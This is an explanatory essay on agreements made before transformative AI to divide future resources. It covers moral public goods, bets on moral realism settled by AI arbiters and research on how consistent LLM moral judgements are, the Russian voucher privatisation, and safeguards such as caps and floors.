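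In Roth Tran's model, this works if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. That would be true of a campaign that persuades a fixed proportion of smokers to quit, because it helps more people when there are more smokers. It would also be true if the damage accelerates, as when a species is about to lose its last habitat. The foundation has to weigh this benefit against the shares' average return and their exposure to the wider market. *Mission insurance* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, adds that the strategy suits charities with one specific aim better than universities, whose aims are broad.

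A charity that funds AI safety could buy shares in AI companies, expecting them to do best when AI progress is fast and safety research is urgent. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, a 2018 discussion, called AI safety one of the most promising uses of this strategy, but warned that it ties a charity's money to a single cause.

A 2022 test of the idea was discouraging. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimated that a simple portfolio of AI stocks would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Under most of its assumptions, a charity did better with a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Across American industries over about 40 years, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after subtracting market-wide movements. Fast progress also leaves less time for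 investments to grow before the money is needed, and when the model included this, no plausible assumptions favoured hedging. The correlation may be higher now, because in 2022 AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google.

### Allies and shared goods

Ava's deal also benefits everybody who shares her values, as if they had made it themselves. The moral value of such a deal can therefore be much greater than the gain to the two people who sign it. But each person who shares Ava's values is then tempted to leave the trading to somebody else.

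The allies could make a collective deal. Suppose Ava also wants some resources for herself and doesn't think it worthwhile to give up low-stakes units on her own. If a thousand like-minded people each agreed to give up a few, her sacrifice would secure 999 others. Moorhouse points out that any one person could refuse to join without better terms, and that negotiating gets harder as the group grows. A very large group would also reach the other ceiling, because if people with Ava's values already owned half of everything, they could at most double their combined holdings.

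A group can gain far more by paying together for something that all its members want. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone. The post *Moral public goods* describes an imaginary kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a cent to him, so he keeps it. But a tax of one dollar on every noble would give the peasants $1,000, which each noble would value at $10.

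Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this to a rich future. In its example, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves, five billion times as much as a shared good that everybody values. If they act separately, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs and $96 trillion on private projects. When they act together, each dollar a person gives brings in ten billion, so they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. A single ruler with the same tastes and all the money would spend nothing on the shared good.

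The ceiling of 1/q doesn't apply here, because nobody has to concentrate resources in an unlikely outcome. The gain grows with the number of contributors, so it is limited when only two governments take part. Each dollar from one would bring in only one from the other, so both would contribute only if they valued the shared good more than half as much as their own projects. Even if they valued it just as much, each would only double the value it gets from its money.

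When many people are involved, each is again tempted to let others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails when one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can hope that the contract will succeed without them. People might even change their values to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. It also finds that coordination would achieve nothing if people gave a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good it did, which is roughly how they behave today.

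### Could a state be a party?

Moorhouse uses individuals in all these examples, and it isn't obvious that governments could take their place. Two equally cautious powers could not insure each other against a small total, because each would need a less cautious partner to take on the risk. A great power with ambitions in space might instead insure a small country, guaranteeing it an income if the total stayed small in return for part of the country's share if space turned out to be valuable.

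Morally motivated deals require a state to have a moral aim. Governments spend money on foreign aid and nature conservation, but they seldom have a settled view of what makes resources valuable, and an election can replace any view they have. A cabinet that risked national wealth on a belief about animal suffering would also risk the wealth of citizens who rejected that belief. An autocrat could state a clearer aim, but it would be his own rather than the country's. Almost every citizen might support a broad aim such as preventing human extinction, but the rival country would probably support it too, so the two countries would lack the difference in aims that allows Ava and Ben to trade.

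Such a deal would also need a way to bind the state. A later president can abandon a deal that an earlier one signed, or a legislature can refuse to fund it, and the payment would come due just when the government had learned it was on the losing side. Enforcing the deal between great powers would require the same inspections and threats as enforcing a division of power, for a smaller gain.

States might also bargain in bad faith. Ord worries that somebody who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. Similarly, a government could announce plans its rival found abhorrent and then ask for compensation to drop them.

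It seems more promising for governments to agree on a division of future resources and let their citizens and charities trade within it. Governments would still determine which of these deals are possible, because they would decide how people acquire those resources and whether courts enforce their contracts.

### Auctions, windfalls and common ownership

Early deals are easiest to enforce if governments auction the new resources. Money would then buy stars or sunlight, so people could bet with wealth they already have. Two people could each put $1 million into escrow, where a third party holds it until the outcome is known, and the winner could bid the $2 million at the auction. The escrow agent would still have to survive the upheaval, and the assets would have to keep their value. They could ask an AI system to judge whether the agreed conditions had occurred.

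Governments have created property of this kind before. In the early 20th century, nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. Companies now routinely trade the licences. Moorhouse suggests that a new mobile phone company could have bet an established one that auctions would take place by a certain date. If they did, the new company would have won money just when it needed to buy a licence. He doesn't know of anyone who made such a bet. An auction of stars would also require governments to change the Outer Space Treaty or interpret it very generously.

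If governments instead gave the resources away, for example as an equal claim for every citizen, present wealth might become a tiny part of the total. Annie could still put her 8 units into escrow today, but Bob could only promise the 30 he would owe her, because they would come from a future windfall he might never receive.

Moorhouse concludes that courts today would not recognise such promises, so the parties would have to enforce them privately. That is hard without the power to seize property. In most common-law countries, he writes, people generally cannot assign income that they expect from a contract that does not yet exist. Even after a government had confirmed the windfall, rules that protect people from their own bad bargains would limit how much of it they could sign away. Instead of assigning the income, Bob could promise to pay a fixed sum if the windfall came, but a court might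 treat that contract as insurance or gambling, and many countries regulate both.

A legislature could solve much of this problem by recognising a standard contract for future windfalls, perhaps with limits on how much anyone may stake. It would have to act before the windfall became certain.

Governments might also make the resources impossible to sell, or keep them in public ownership. Annie then couldn't buy them from Bob, but people could still trade influence over how society used them. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, and would probably forbid any equivalent scheme, but swapping one vote for another can be legal. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched voters in different states. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted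 for Nader. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that honest swaps "without money changing hands" were legal, as Ord recounts.

A swap could also depend on an outcome that nobody yet knows. One voter might promise to support another's plans for public land in space if mining there proved profitable, in return for support for her own plans if it did not. Moorhouse knows of no precedent for this but guesses that the law would allow it. Ordinary voters could not check that the other had kept the bargain, because ballots are secret. Legislators, however, usually vote in public and routinely trade support for each other's bills. Delegates to an international body that managed space resources could do the same, which may be more practical for states than promising to hand over the resources themselves.

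## Bets on what moral inquiry will conclude

Ava could buy Ben's high-stakes units only if they could tell which case had come about. It is easy to tell whether mining in space turns a profit, but much harder to tell whether a moral view is correct. Moorhouse's essay for Forethought discusses several normative-stakes deals, which depend on what later inquiry concludes about a moral or philosophical question.

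His main example is a bet on moral realism between Ava and Ben, similar to Adam and Annie's. Ava cares more about having resources if there are moral facts, while Ben's motives are the same either way, so he will pay her if realism turns out to be true and she will pay him if it doesn't.

Suppose both think realism has an even chance of being correct. Ben will pay 10 units if it is, and Ava will pay 11 if it isn't, so Ben gains half a unit on average. Ava values each unit three times as much if realism is correct. Counting a unit as worth 1 to her if realism is false, her expected gain is

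0.5 × 3 × 10 − 0.5 × 11 = 9.5

If she valued units equally in both cases, she would lose half a unit on average and refuse.

Moorhouse also suggests bets on whether a totalist view of population ethics is right, which theory of consciousness is correct, and whether someone who uploads her mind to a computer survives the process. On a totalist view, a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves it. The bet on uploading could appeal even to someone with no moral aims. She might need savings for thousands of years if she would survive, but might prefer to spend the money now if she wouldn't.

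### From the question to the verdict

Ava and Ben first have to agree on the wording of the question. MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value. But he notes that some philosophers leave out "objective", which makes subjectivism a weak form of realism. Subjectivism is roughly the view that right and wrong depend on a person's own attitudes. An arbiter who used the looser definition might rule for Ava even if Ben would win under the stricter one.

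They then choose the arbiter. This could be a wise friend they both trust, but few pairs have one, so Moorhouse suggests that they name an AI model instead, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. It would have no personal relationship with either of them, its biases might be easier to audit than a human's, and it could have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

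Before the model rules, it has to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour that Ava and Ben agreed on in advance. One possible test, from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), is to put the same moral question to the model in plain and negated form. The model would fail if it agreed both that realism is correct and that realism is not correct.

On the agreed date, the model reviews what philosophers and AI systems have concluded, does its own reasoning, and either rules for Ava or Ben or declares the deal void. Moorhouse thinks the wait might be short, because an intelligence explosion could settle old philosophical questions within a few years.

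### What a bad verdict costs

Errors and void verdicts both reduce the bet's value to Ava. In the table, the arbiter is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true.

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Ava's gain if there is always a verdict | Ava's gain if half of all bets end void |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
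| 50% | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Ava should want an arbiter that declares the bet void when it is unsure, because a void verdict only wastes an opportunity, while a wrong one can take 11 units from her when she values them most. Ben has no reason to care about accuracy, because he gains half a unit on average even if the arbiter tosses a coin. Ava would therefore have to insist on the tests and probably pay for them.

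A hidden bias in the arbiter would be worse for Ava. Suppose the arbiter never wrongly rules for realism, but rules against it in 40% of the cases where realism is correct. Its overall error rate is only 20%, but Ava now loses 3.1 units on average and Ben gains 4.7. If both knew about the bias, they could lower Ava's payment from 11 units to 4.5, and she would gain about 4. Ava and Ben could use a biased arbiter as long as they knew the direction and size of its bias.

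### AI models as moral judges

Researchers can't measure how often AI models are wrong about moral realism, because they have no answers to check against, but they can test whether a model changes its moral verdicts when only irrelevant details change.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Four models from late 2024 and early 2025 judged each post and several edited versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of how often the models' verdicts changed when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The researchers also presented a sample of cases in three formats, which differed in where the instructions appeared, whether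 the explanation came before the verdict, and whether there were any instructions. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

The method may explain part of that last result. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to sort into verdicts, and two human checkers agreed on the right category for only about two-thirds of a sample. Newer models may also be more consistent. But verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, and the question of whether there are moral facts is more ambiguous than the question of who was at fault in a quarrel.

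Training a model to be more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging which arguments were best. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But in 44% of everyday disputes, it still sided with each party when that party told the story, almost as often as before. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also wrote "must" and "should" much more often. A model like this might do well on Ava and Ben's consistency tests and sound more authoritative without being any wiser.

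The same researchers compared the model's judgements of arguments with human ratings. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments, the untrained model chose the same one 93% of the time. When people were almost evenly divided, it agreed with the majority only 55% of the time, and a much larger model did so 57% of the time. Perhaps neither argument was better in those cases, but most questions worth betting on are ones where good arguments are closely matched.

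Models seem to know most of the relevant arguments. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared their lists with ones by professional philosophers. Three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. In a separate comparison of 11 models, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. An arbiter is therefore unlikely to overlook the main arguments. However, four small models, one with three billion parameters, covered 81% to 86%, which suggests that the test mostly measures knowledge. Ava and Ben need an arbiter that can also weigh the arguments, which Zhu and Lazar describe as a more advanced ability.

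Models also have moral leanings. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, finds that they tend to judge actions by their consequences, try to avoid harm and reflect Western norms. Anyone betting against totalism should want better odds if such a model is the judge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeats of the Moral Machine experiment, in which participants choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Models expressed almost absolute preferences where people were more divided, and their answers depended on the language of the question. Such a confident arbiter might seldom declare a bet void, and an American and a Chinese party would have to negotiate which language to use.

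A panel of models might not cancel out these leanings. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated moral dilemmas alone or after a group discussion, and the groups were more utilitarian.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Even an excellent arbiter can't settle a bet on a moral question that has no correct answer. *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, on the site Reducing Suffering, gives one reply to people who would bet on realism, which is that the idea is too confused to bet on, like a square circle. If so, the arbiter should declare the bet void. MacAskill suggests that people who reject realism could replace the "correct" view with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But two bettors might end up with different preferences after ideal reflection, and then no single verdict could be right for both.

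There is some reason to expect agreement. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, and might reason about ethics better than any human.

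In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that today's moral agreement won't last. People value health partly because it helps with almost any aim. Once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly, a life designed for constant bliss might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also reflected very little so far, and their views may diverge as they reflect more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

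MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people's moral views to converge if there are no moral facts. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what wellbeing is and which of countless possible experiences contain the most of it. They might also differ over how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions. If there are moral facts, more people might come to agree, but the truth might seem so alien that they wouldn't want to act on it.

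This argument is stronger against expecting people to agree on an ideal future than against every possible bet, because Ava and Ben need an answer to only one question. Two people could disagree about nearly everything a perfect world would contain and still agree that adding happy people makes a world better. But if reflection leads to different answers from different starting points, the verdict will depend on which model they choose. Each will then want the model whose verdict is most likely to favour them, and if both can predict that verdict, they will no longer have the uncertainty the bet depends on.

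Ava and Ben could settle a bet on moral realism by testing whether different thinkers reach the same moral views after reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that any version of realism on which people can learn the moral facts should predict some agreement among aliens, AI systems and other thinkers with enough time to reflect. Ava and Ben could have several developers train models separately, let each model reflect, and see whether the models agree. But models trained on the same human writing might agree for that reason alone.

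Models can also settle on an answer because of how people prompt them. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told models to correct their moral answers and found that performance stabilised. They traced this to the repeated instructions, which kept activating the same moral concepts.

Philosophers call a stable result of such revision a reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements about cases no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links this kind of coherence in language models to greater accuracy. This link is encouraging, but researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know.

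### Do these bets reward the true view?

Moorhouse argues that normative-stakes deals tend to move resources towards people who act on the true moral view, whatever it is, because those people win their bets. Suppose three equally rich groups all consider their three moral views equally likely, and each cares about resources only if its own view is correct. Each group gives up its claims in the two cases where it is wrong, in return for the others' claims in the case where it is right. If the arbiter is always correct, the group with the true view ends up with all three groups' resources.

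If the arbiter is right 60% of the time, that group has a 60% chance of everything and a 40% chance of nothing, which on average is still better than its original third. If the arbiter only guesses, the average is a third again, and society has risked its whole future with no expected gain. The argument therefore depends on the arbiter being better than chance, and even then a great deal could go wrong if people stake everything.

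It also requires people to stake in proportion to how much they would really care. Carlsmith tests this in his criticism of the "realist's wager", the idea that people should act as if a strong form of realism were true because little or nothing would matter otherwise. He imagines a choice between two buttons, one that saves a single life if realism is true and another that saves some number of lives if it is false. If Ava thinks realism has an even chance of being true and would care three times as much if it were, she should prefer the first button even when the second would save two people. In the previous section, she gave the high-stakes case a 10% chance and cared 100 times as much about it. If she applied those numbers to lives, she would choose a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving 11.

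Carlsmith would press the second button even if it had only a 50% chance of saving one person when realism was false. He thinks realism is probably false, and would still care about the person if it were. Many people who say that morality matters much more if realism is true might make the same choice. If they bet according to what they say, they could give up resources they would still badly want if realism were false.

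Most people may not want such a bet. A conservationist who would protect forests whatever philosophers concluded has no reason to want more money if they conclude that she is right. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish people like her from those who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned they were wrong. They doubt that many people today would change course in this way. The few who would could find plenty of partners like Ben, but their bets would involve only a small part of the world's resources.

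The winner of a bet on realism may also be wrong about what the moral facts are, and so spend the money on a mistaken theory. A bet on a particular theory, such as totalism, avoids this problem if the winner still wants to act on that theory.

### Could states or churches bet?

Two governments could in principle each stake some of their future resources on the view that justifies their rule. The joint superintelligence that OscarD proposed would come close to this, since each government would expect reflection to vindicate its values. But a government that based its authority on a doctrine could hardly accept an AI's finding that the doctrine was false. If it lost, it would have to give resources to its rival while its own citizens asked why it was still in charge. It would have strong reason to call the AI biased, and the evidence on language and Western norms would give it a plausible excuse.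 Even if both governments honored the bet, the gains would be limited, because each of two equally powerful states could at most double its influence.

Religious communities might seem to have more to gain from such bets. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who worship different deities and can't easily compromise, because no single activity counts as worship of both. A bet would be one of the few trades open to them, since each might care about resources mainly if their own deity exists.

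Yet many religious believers would reject the procedure. They might want AI advice only within the limits of their faith, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone certain of a doctrine would not expect to learn anything from an arbiter's verdict. Some religions also forbid gambling.

Communities sometimes change their moral doctrines for reasons other than argument. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that members should stop entering plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A large bet could create similar pressure, because a church that would lose money if its doctrine were judged false might change the doctrine before that happened.

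Anyone might struggle to accept a verdict they found abhorrent. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining the conclusions of very long reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The losing side might not understand the reasoning, let alone find it a good reason to honor the bet. Escrow would solve this for two people betting money, but not for two armed states. The parties could agree in advance on grounds for voiding the deal, though a loser would be tempted to use them to escape a fair verdict.

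### Smaller bets about sentience

Bets on whether particular animals or AI systems can suffer, such as Clara and David's deal about wild animals, avoid some of these problems. Scientists can gather relevant evidence about an animal's nerves or behaviour, although they still need a theory of consciousness to interpret it. The answer also affects how much good money can do, so people have a clearer reason to want more money in one case than in the other.

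Suppose one foundation works on the welfare of AI systems and another buys malaria nets. The first can use money much better if AI systems can suffer, while the second can use it equally well either way. They put $2 million in escrow and ask a panel of experts to estimate, in 2032, the probability that the leading AI systems at that time can suffer. The first foundation will receive that percentage of the money and the second the rest. If both now expect an estimate of 20%, the first should contribute slightly more than $400,000 and the second slightly less than $1.6 million, so that the second expects a small gain from the deal. An estimate of 60% would give the first foundation $1.2 million, and an estimate of 5% would give it $100,000.

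Because the payment depends on a probability, the panel doesn't have to give a yes-or-no answer, and a small mistake changes the payment only slightly. Its members should probably be human, since developers can train AI models to say particular things about their own consciousness.

A government could make a similar commitment without anyone to bet against. In 2021, Britain extended its animal welfare bill to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review it commissioned found strong evidence that they were sentient. A legislature could decide now what funding or protection AI systems would receive if a future review reached a given level of confidence that they were sentient. This would probably be easier before companies knew how much a positive finding would cost them.

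## The case against committing early, and proposed safeguards

The main objection to early agreements is that nobody understands the world after transformative AI well enough to know what they would be giving up. Moorhouse, in his essay for Forethought, treats this as the most serious worry about his own proposal. Most countries don't let children marry, take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts, even if they want to, because adults doubt that children understand what they would be giving up. Similarly, someone might sell her claim to future resources because she can't imagine wanting much more than she has, and later discover how much she could have done with it, and a government could make the same mistake on behalf of a billion people.

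### Losing a bet and making a bad one

Bob agreed to give Annie 30 units if the total turned out large, and Annie agreed to give Bob 8 if it turned out small. If the total is large, Bob may regret signing. That would not make the deal a mistake, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to buy fire insurance.

But suppose that after long reflection, Bob learns he was wrong to value resources by their logarithm, because he has projects that could use the hundredth unit as well as the first. By that standard, the deal was a pure loss from the day he signed, since it left him with 11 fewer units on average. Signing would be just as bad a mistake if the total turned out small and Annie gave him resources, although he would then be less likely to notice.

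It may be hard to tell whether Bob has corrected his values or merely changed them. A woman who takes up an expensive hobby at 60 didn't necessarily reason badly when she chose a modest pension at 30. If reflection changes people without bringing them closer to any truth, there may have been no error, though they still have to live with the choices they made when younger.

### Losses that nobody can earn back

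People can recover from many bad bargains by working. Someone who loses $100,000 and can save $5,000 a year will replace it in 20 years, ignoring interest. But if AI systems did nearly all paid work, most income would come from owning assets. A person who had sold nine-tenths of her claims on those assets would never catch up if everyone's claims grew at the same rate.

She might still live very well. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a tenth of her original share would be worth 100 times as much as the whole share is today. But she could not recover her influence relative to other people's, which would matter a great deal if owners decided how to use the stars.

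Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945 largely through the work and skills of their people. In an economy where machines did the work, a country that had signed away most of its chips and energy could not recover that way.

### Russia's vouchers

Moorhouse takes his historical warning from Russia in the 1990s, though the record supports only part of his account. He writes that the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, that most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and that a few insiders ended up rich.

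Lieberman and Nellis (1995) explain in *Russia*, a World Bank volume, that every Russian, whatever their age or income, could collect one voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Holders could exchange it for company shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who took part in the programme, report that the fee for a voucher was 25 rubles, or about five cents, and that Russians had collected almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993.

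According to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*, the price was 9,200 rubles on 2 October 1992, the day after the launch, and fell to 3,950 by the following March. It reached nearly 50,000 in March 1994 and dropped to 20,000 that June, but high inflation makes these figures hard to compare. In dollars, a voucher cost less than $10 for most of the first half of 1993. Boycko and colleagues calculated that the auction prices of those months valued the whole of Russian industry at about $5 billion, roughly the value of one large American company. (The auctions had not yet included the most valuable oil, gas and mining companies.)

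Most Russians probably didn't sell their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* cites a poll from the last weeks of the programme in which 30% had sold them for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. About 46% had invested them, some in unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the proceeds. By mid-1994, more than 40 million Russians held shares in a company or a fund, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*.

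Even careful investors got little, because the rules favoured company insiders. In 78% of the firms registered for privatisation by July 1993, staff chose an option that let workers and managers buy 51% of the shares. They paid 1.7 times the official July 1992 value, while prices rose more than tenfold in a year. Voucher holders then bid for part of the remainder, typically about a fifth of the company. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, an undated summary, estimates that the investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but obtained only 5.7% of the ownership of privatised firms.

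Economists and political scientists still dispute how Russia's later inequality arose. Many accounts blame the "loans for shares" scheme of 1995–96, in which businessmen lent the government money against stakes in 12 large companies and kept the stakes when it didn't repay. In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but finds that the stakes made up only 8–10% of the stock market's value. The biggest discounts went to Soviet-era managers buying into their own companies. Only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires in 2008 had any connection to the scheme. Treisman attributes the fortunes mainly to rising commodity prices, the restructuring of companies and the stock market boom that followed. He also finds that the oil companies the new tycoons bought increased their output much faster than state-owned ones, so concentrated ownership may have helped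 the economy even if it was acquired unfairly.

It also isn't clear that people who sold their vouchers made a mistake. By Treisman's figures, money invested in a broad range of Russian shares in November 1995 would have grown about 35-fold by May 2008. But before the 1996 election, the investor George Soros reportedly called a stake in the oil company Sibneft worthless, because he expected the Communists to win and cancel the sales. If a professional investor could think that, a pensioner who sold for cash in 1993 may have made a sensible choice that turned out badly.

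The Russian case therefore suggests that well-placed people will shape the terms while everyone else is still working out what they own. It is only weak evidence that ordinary people will throw away claims they don't understand. World Bank evaluators later suggested a rule about the sale itself as one remedy. Estonia exchanged vouchers only for minority stakes in companies that already had a controlling private owner, which gave voucher holders a better chance of receiving shares that kept their value.

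### Who may sign for whom

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts, such as those taken on to win independence, mainly benefit later generations, who can fairly share the burden. An early agreement might likewise spare later generations from living under a single victor, but it would also bind them to terms they did not choose.

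Voters who dislike an ordinary treaty can elect a government that withdraws from it. The proposals for AI enforcement try to make withdrawal impossible, because a rival won't trust a promise that the next president can cancel. This would also take away later citizens' choice to leave. But a race that ends in total victory would bind later generations without their consent too. An agreement that leaves many questions open seems to serve those generations better than either a detailed settlement or no agreement.

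A treaty that divides everything between the United States and China could also hurt other countries. Whether it meets Moorhouse's condition that "nobody else is hurt" depends on what those countries would get without it. In his model they get nothing with or without a treaty, so they lose nothing. Suppose instead that without a treaty there is a 20% chance that neither power dominates, in which case other countries keep 5,000 of the 10,000 units and the two powers get 2,500 each. Other countries could then expect 1,000 units on average without a treaty, and they would lose this if the two powers signed one.

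At even odds, the surplus would easily cover a guaranteed 1,000 units for other countries. The deal would then hurt nobody by this measure, but only if the two powers honored the guarantee.

Other countries might reply that 1,000 units is a poor offer for something that was already partly theirs. If sunlight and stars belong equally to everyone, people outside the United States and China own nearly four-fifths of them. The principle that unowned resources belong to whoever uses them first would hardly justify a treaty that divides them before anyone has used them.

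Deals between individuals can also hurt outsiders. If wealth buys political power, a bet that makes one person vastly richer affects everyone living under the laws she can then influence. Small bets would most easily satisfy Moorhouse's condition.

### Keeping bargains that nobody signed

One reader replied to Moorhouse that some agents would not need to make these deals in advance. In the reader's version of the insurance example, people think a great deal after the storm and then honour the contract they would have signed beforehand, with an insurance company paying everyone whose house burned down and collecting a little from everyone else.

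The idea draws on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A being that can predict people's choices very reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing. But given the choice before the toss, you would have committed to paying, since that policy is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

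Someone who makes updateless choices pays the $100. She follows the policy that looked best before she learned how the coin landed, even if it landed against her. A country that reasoned this way could win the race and still give half its resources to its defeated rival, because it would have agreed to that split when the odds were even.

With this solution, nobody would have to negotiate under uncertainty or lock in terms before they were wise enough to choose them. It might also require little trust beforehand. In Moorhouse's model, when two rival countries are equally likely to win, each should adopt a policy of sharing if doing so gives it more than about an 8% chance that the other would share if it won.

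After its victory, the winner would get nothing in return for sharing. Many decision theorists think it should keep everything, because its choice can no longer cause anything good to happen to it. Leaders who know no decision theory would probably agree. Even a winner inclined to be updateless would need to believe that what its rival would have done after winning depended on its own choice. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor provides that link. The winner of an AI race would have to infer that link from evidence about the defeated government, perhaps with help from AI systems that could model how its leaders would have behaved.

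The winner would also decide for itself how much it owed. If it decided that the odds had been even all along, it would owe its rival 5,000 units. If it decided that its chance of winning had always been 95%, and that the two sides would have split the surplus equally, it would owe only about 1,850. The reader who proposed the idea conceded that not every agent may be capable of this reasoning when it first matters, and still supported early deals that reduce conflict. Such deals could include a clause saying that a better arrangement, if later agents find one, takes priority.

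Replying to Forethought's summary of the essay, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a middle option. The parties would sign only the general principles of the exchange and trust wiser people, or AI systems, to interpret them fairly. He suspected that truly wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes. Unlike an unmade bargain, a signed principle would give the loser something to appeal to. But the most capable countries have interpreted the vague part of the Outer Space Treaty in their own favour, and a country that had won everything would have even less reason to accept anyone else's reading. A short text with one firm number, such as a minimum share for the loser, looks safer than principles alone.

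### What each safeguard would stop

Moorhouse would gradually allow the most promising deals, with safeguards. He accepts that no safeguard is foolproof and that strict ones would also block some good deals.

A test of understanding would stop people from signing when they were confused or under pressure. It would still pass anyone who understood every clause but wanted the wrong things, unless examiners also judged wisdom, and people already disagree about how strict such tests should be for euthanasia or organ donation. In Russia, the factory managers would surely have passed. So would many of the sellers, since someone who needs money for food can know exactly what she is selling. Czechoslovakia used a cruder filter. According to Lieberman and Nellis, it charged about $35 for its vouchers, roughly a week's wages, and didn't let people sell them for cash. Such a fee discourages poor people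 as well as uninterested ones.

A country can guard against rash commitments by slowing down its own decisions. Sweden changes its constitution only after parliament has passed the same text twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for treaties about the long-term future could restrain a rash leader in a democracy. It wouldn't protect citizens who can't vote their leaders out, and an intelligence explosion might not leave time for an election.

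Capping the share of an eventual claim that anyone may stake would limit the damage from every kind of mistake, including those no test can detect. Moorhouse gives 10% as an example. The table shows how this cap would affect Ava's trade in high-stakes units and a division between two equally matched powers, where the winner would hand over at most a tenth.

| | No deal | 10% cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
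| Ava's expected impact, one partner | 545 | 594 | 1,040 |
| Ava's expected impact, large market | 545 | 990 | 5,000 |
| Value of the deal to each power | 100 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The cap removes about nine-tenths of Ava's gain, whether she has one partner or many. The two powers keep more than half of theirs, because the first tenth does the most to protect a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing. A cap therefore works better for a treaty than for Ava, and two governments could adopt one by agreeing to share less. For individuals, a legislature would have to add up all of a person's deals, because someone who made ten in a row, each for a tenth of what she had left, could end up with only 35% of her claim. Moorhouse also suggests capping how much any one person may own, which would limit concentration even if everyone had bet sensibly.

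A floor protects an amount instead of a percentage. It would stop people from gambling away what they need to live on, but a rich person could still lose nearly everything above it. It would also shrink some useful deals. If nobody could drop below 5 units, Annie could promise Bob only 5 in the small case, and he would give at most 33 in return, compared with 50 for all 10. Governments could enforce floors for individuals, since many already stop creditors from seizing basic household goods. Between states, a guaranteed minimum for the loser is itself a division of resources, and someone would have to enforce it against the winner.

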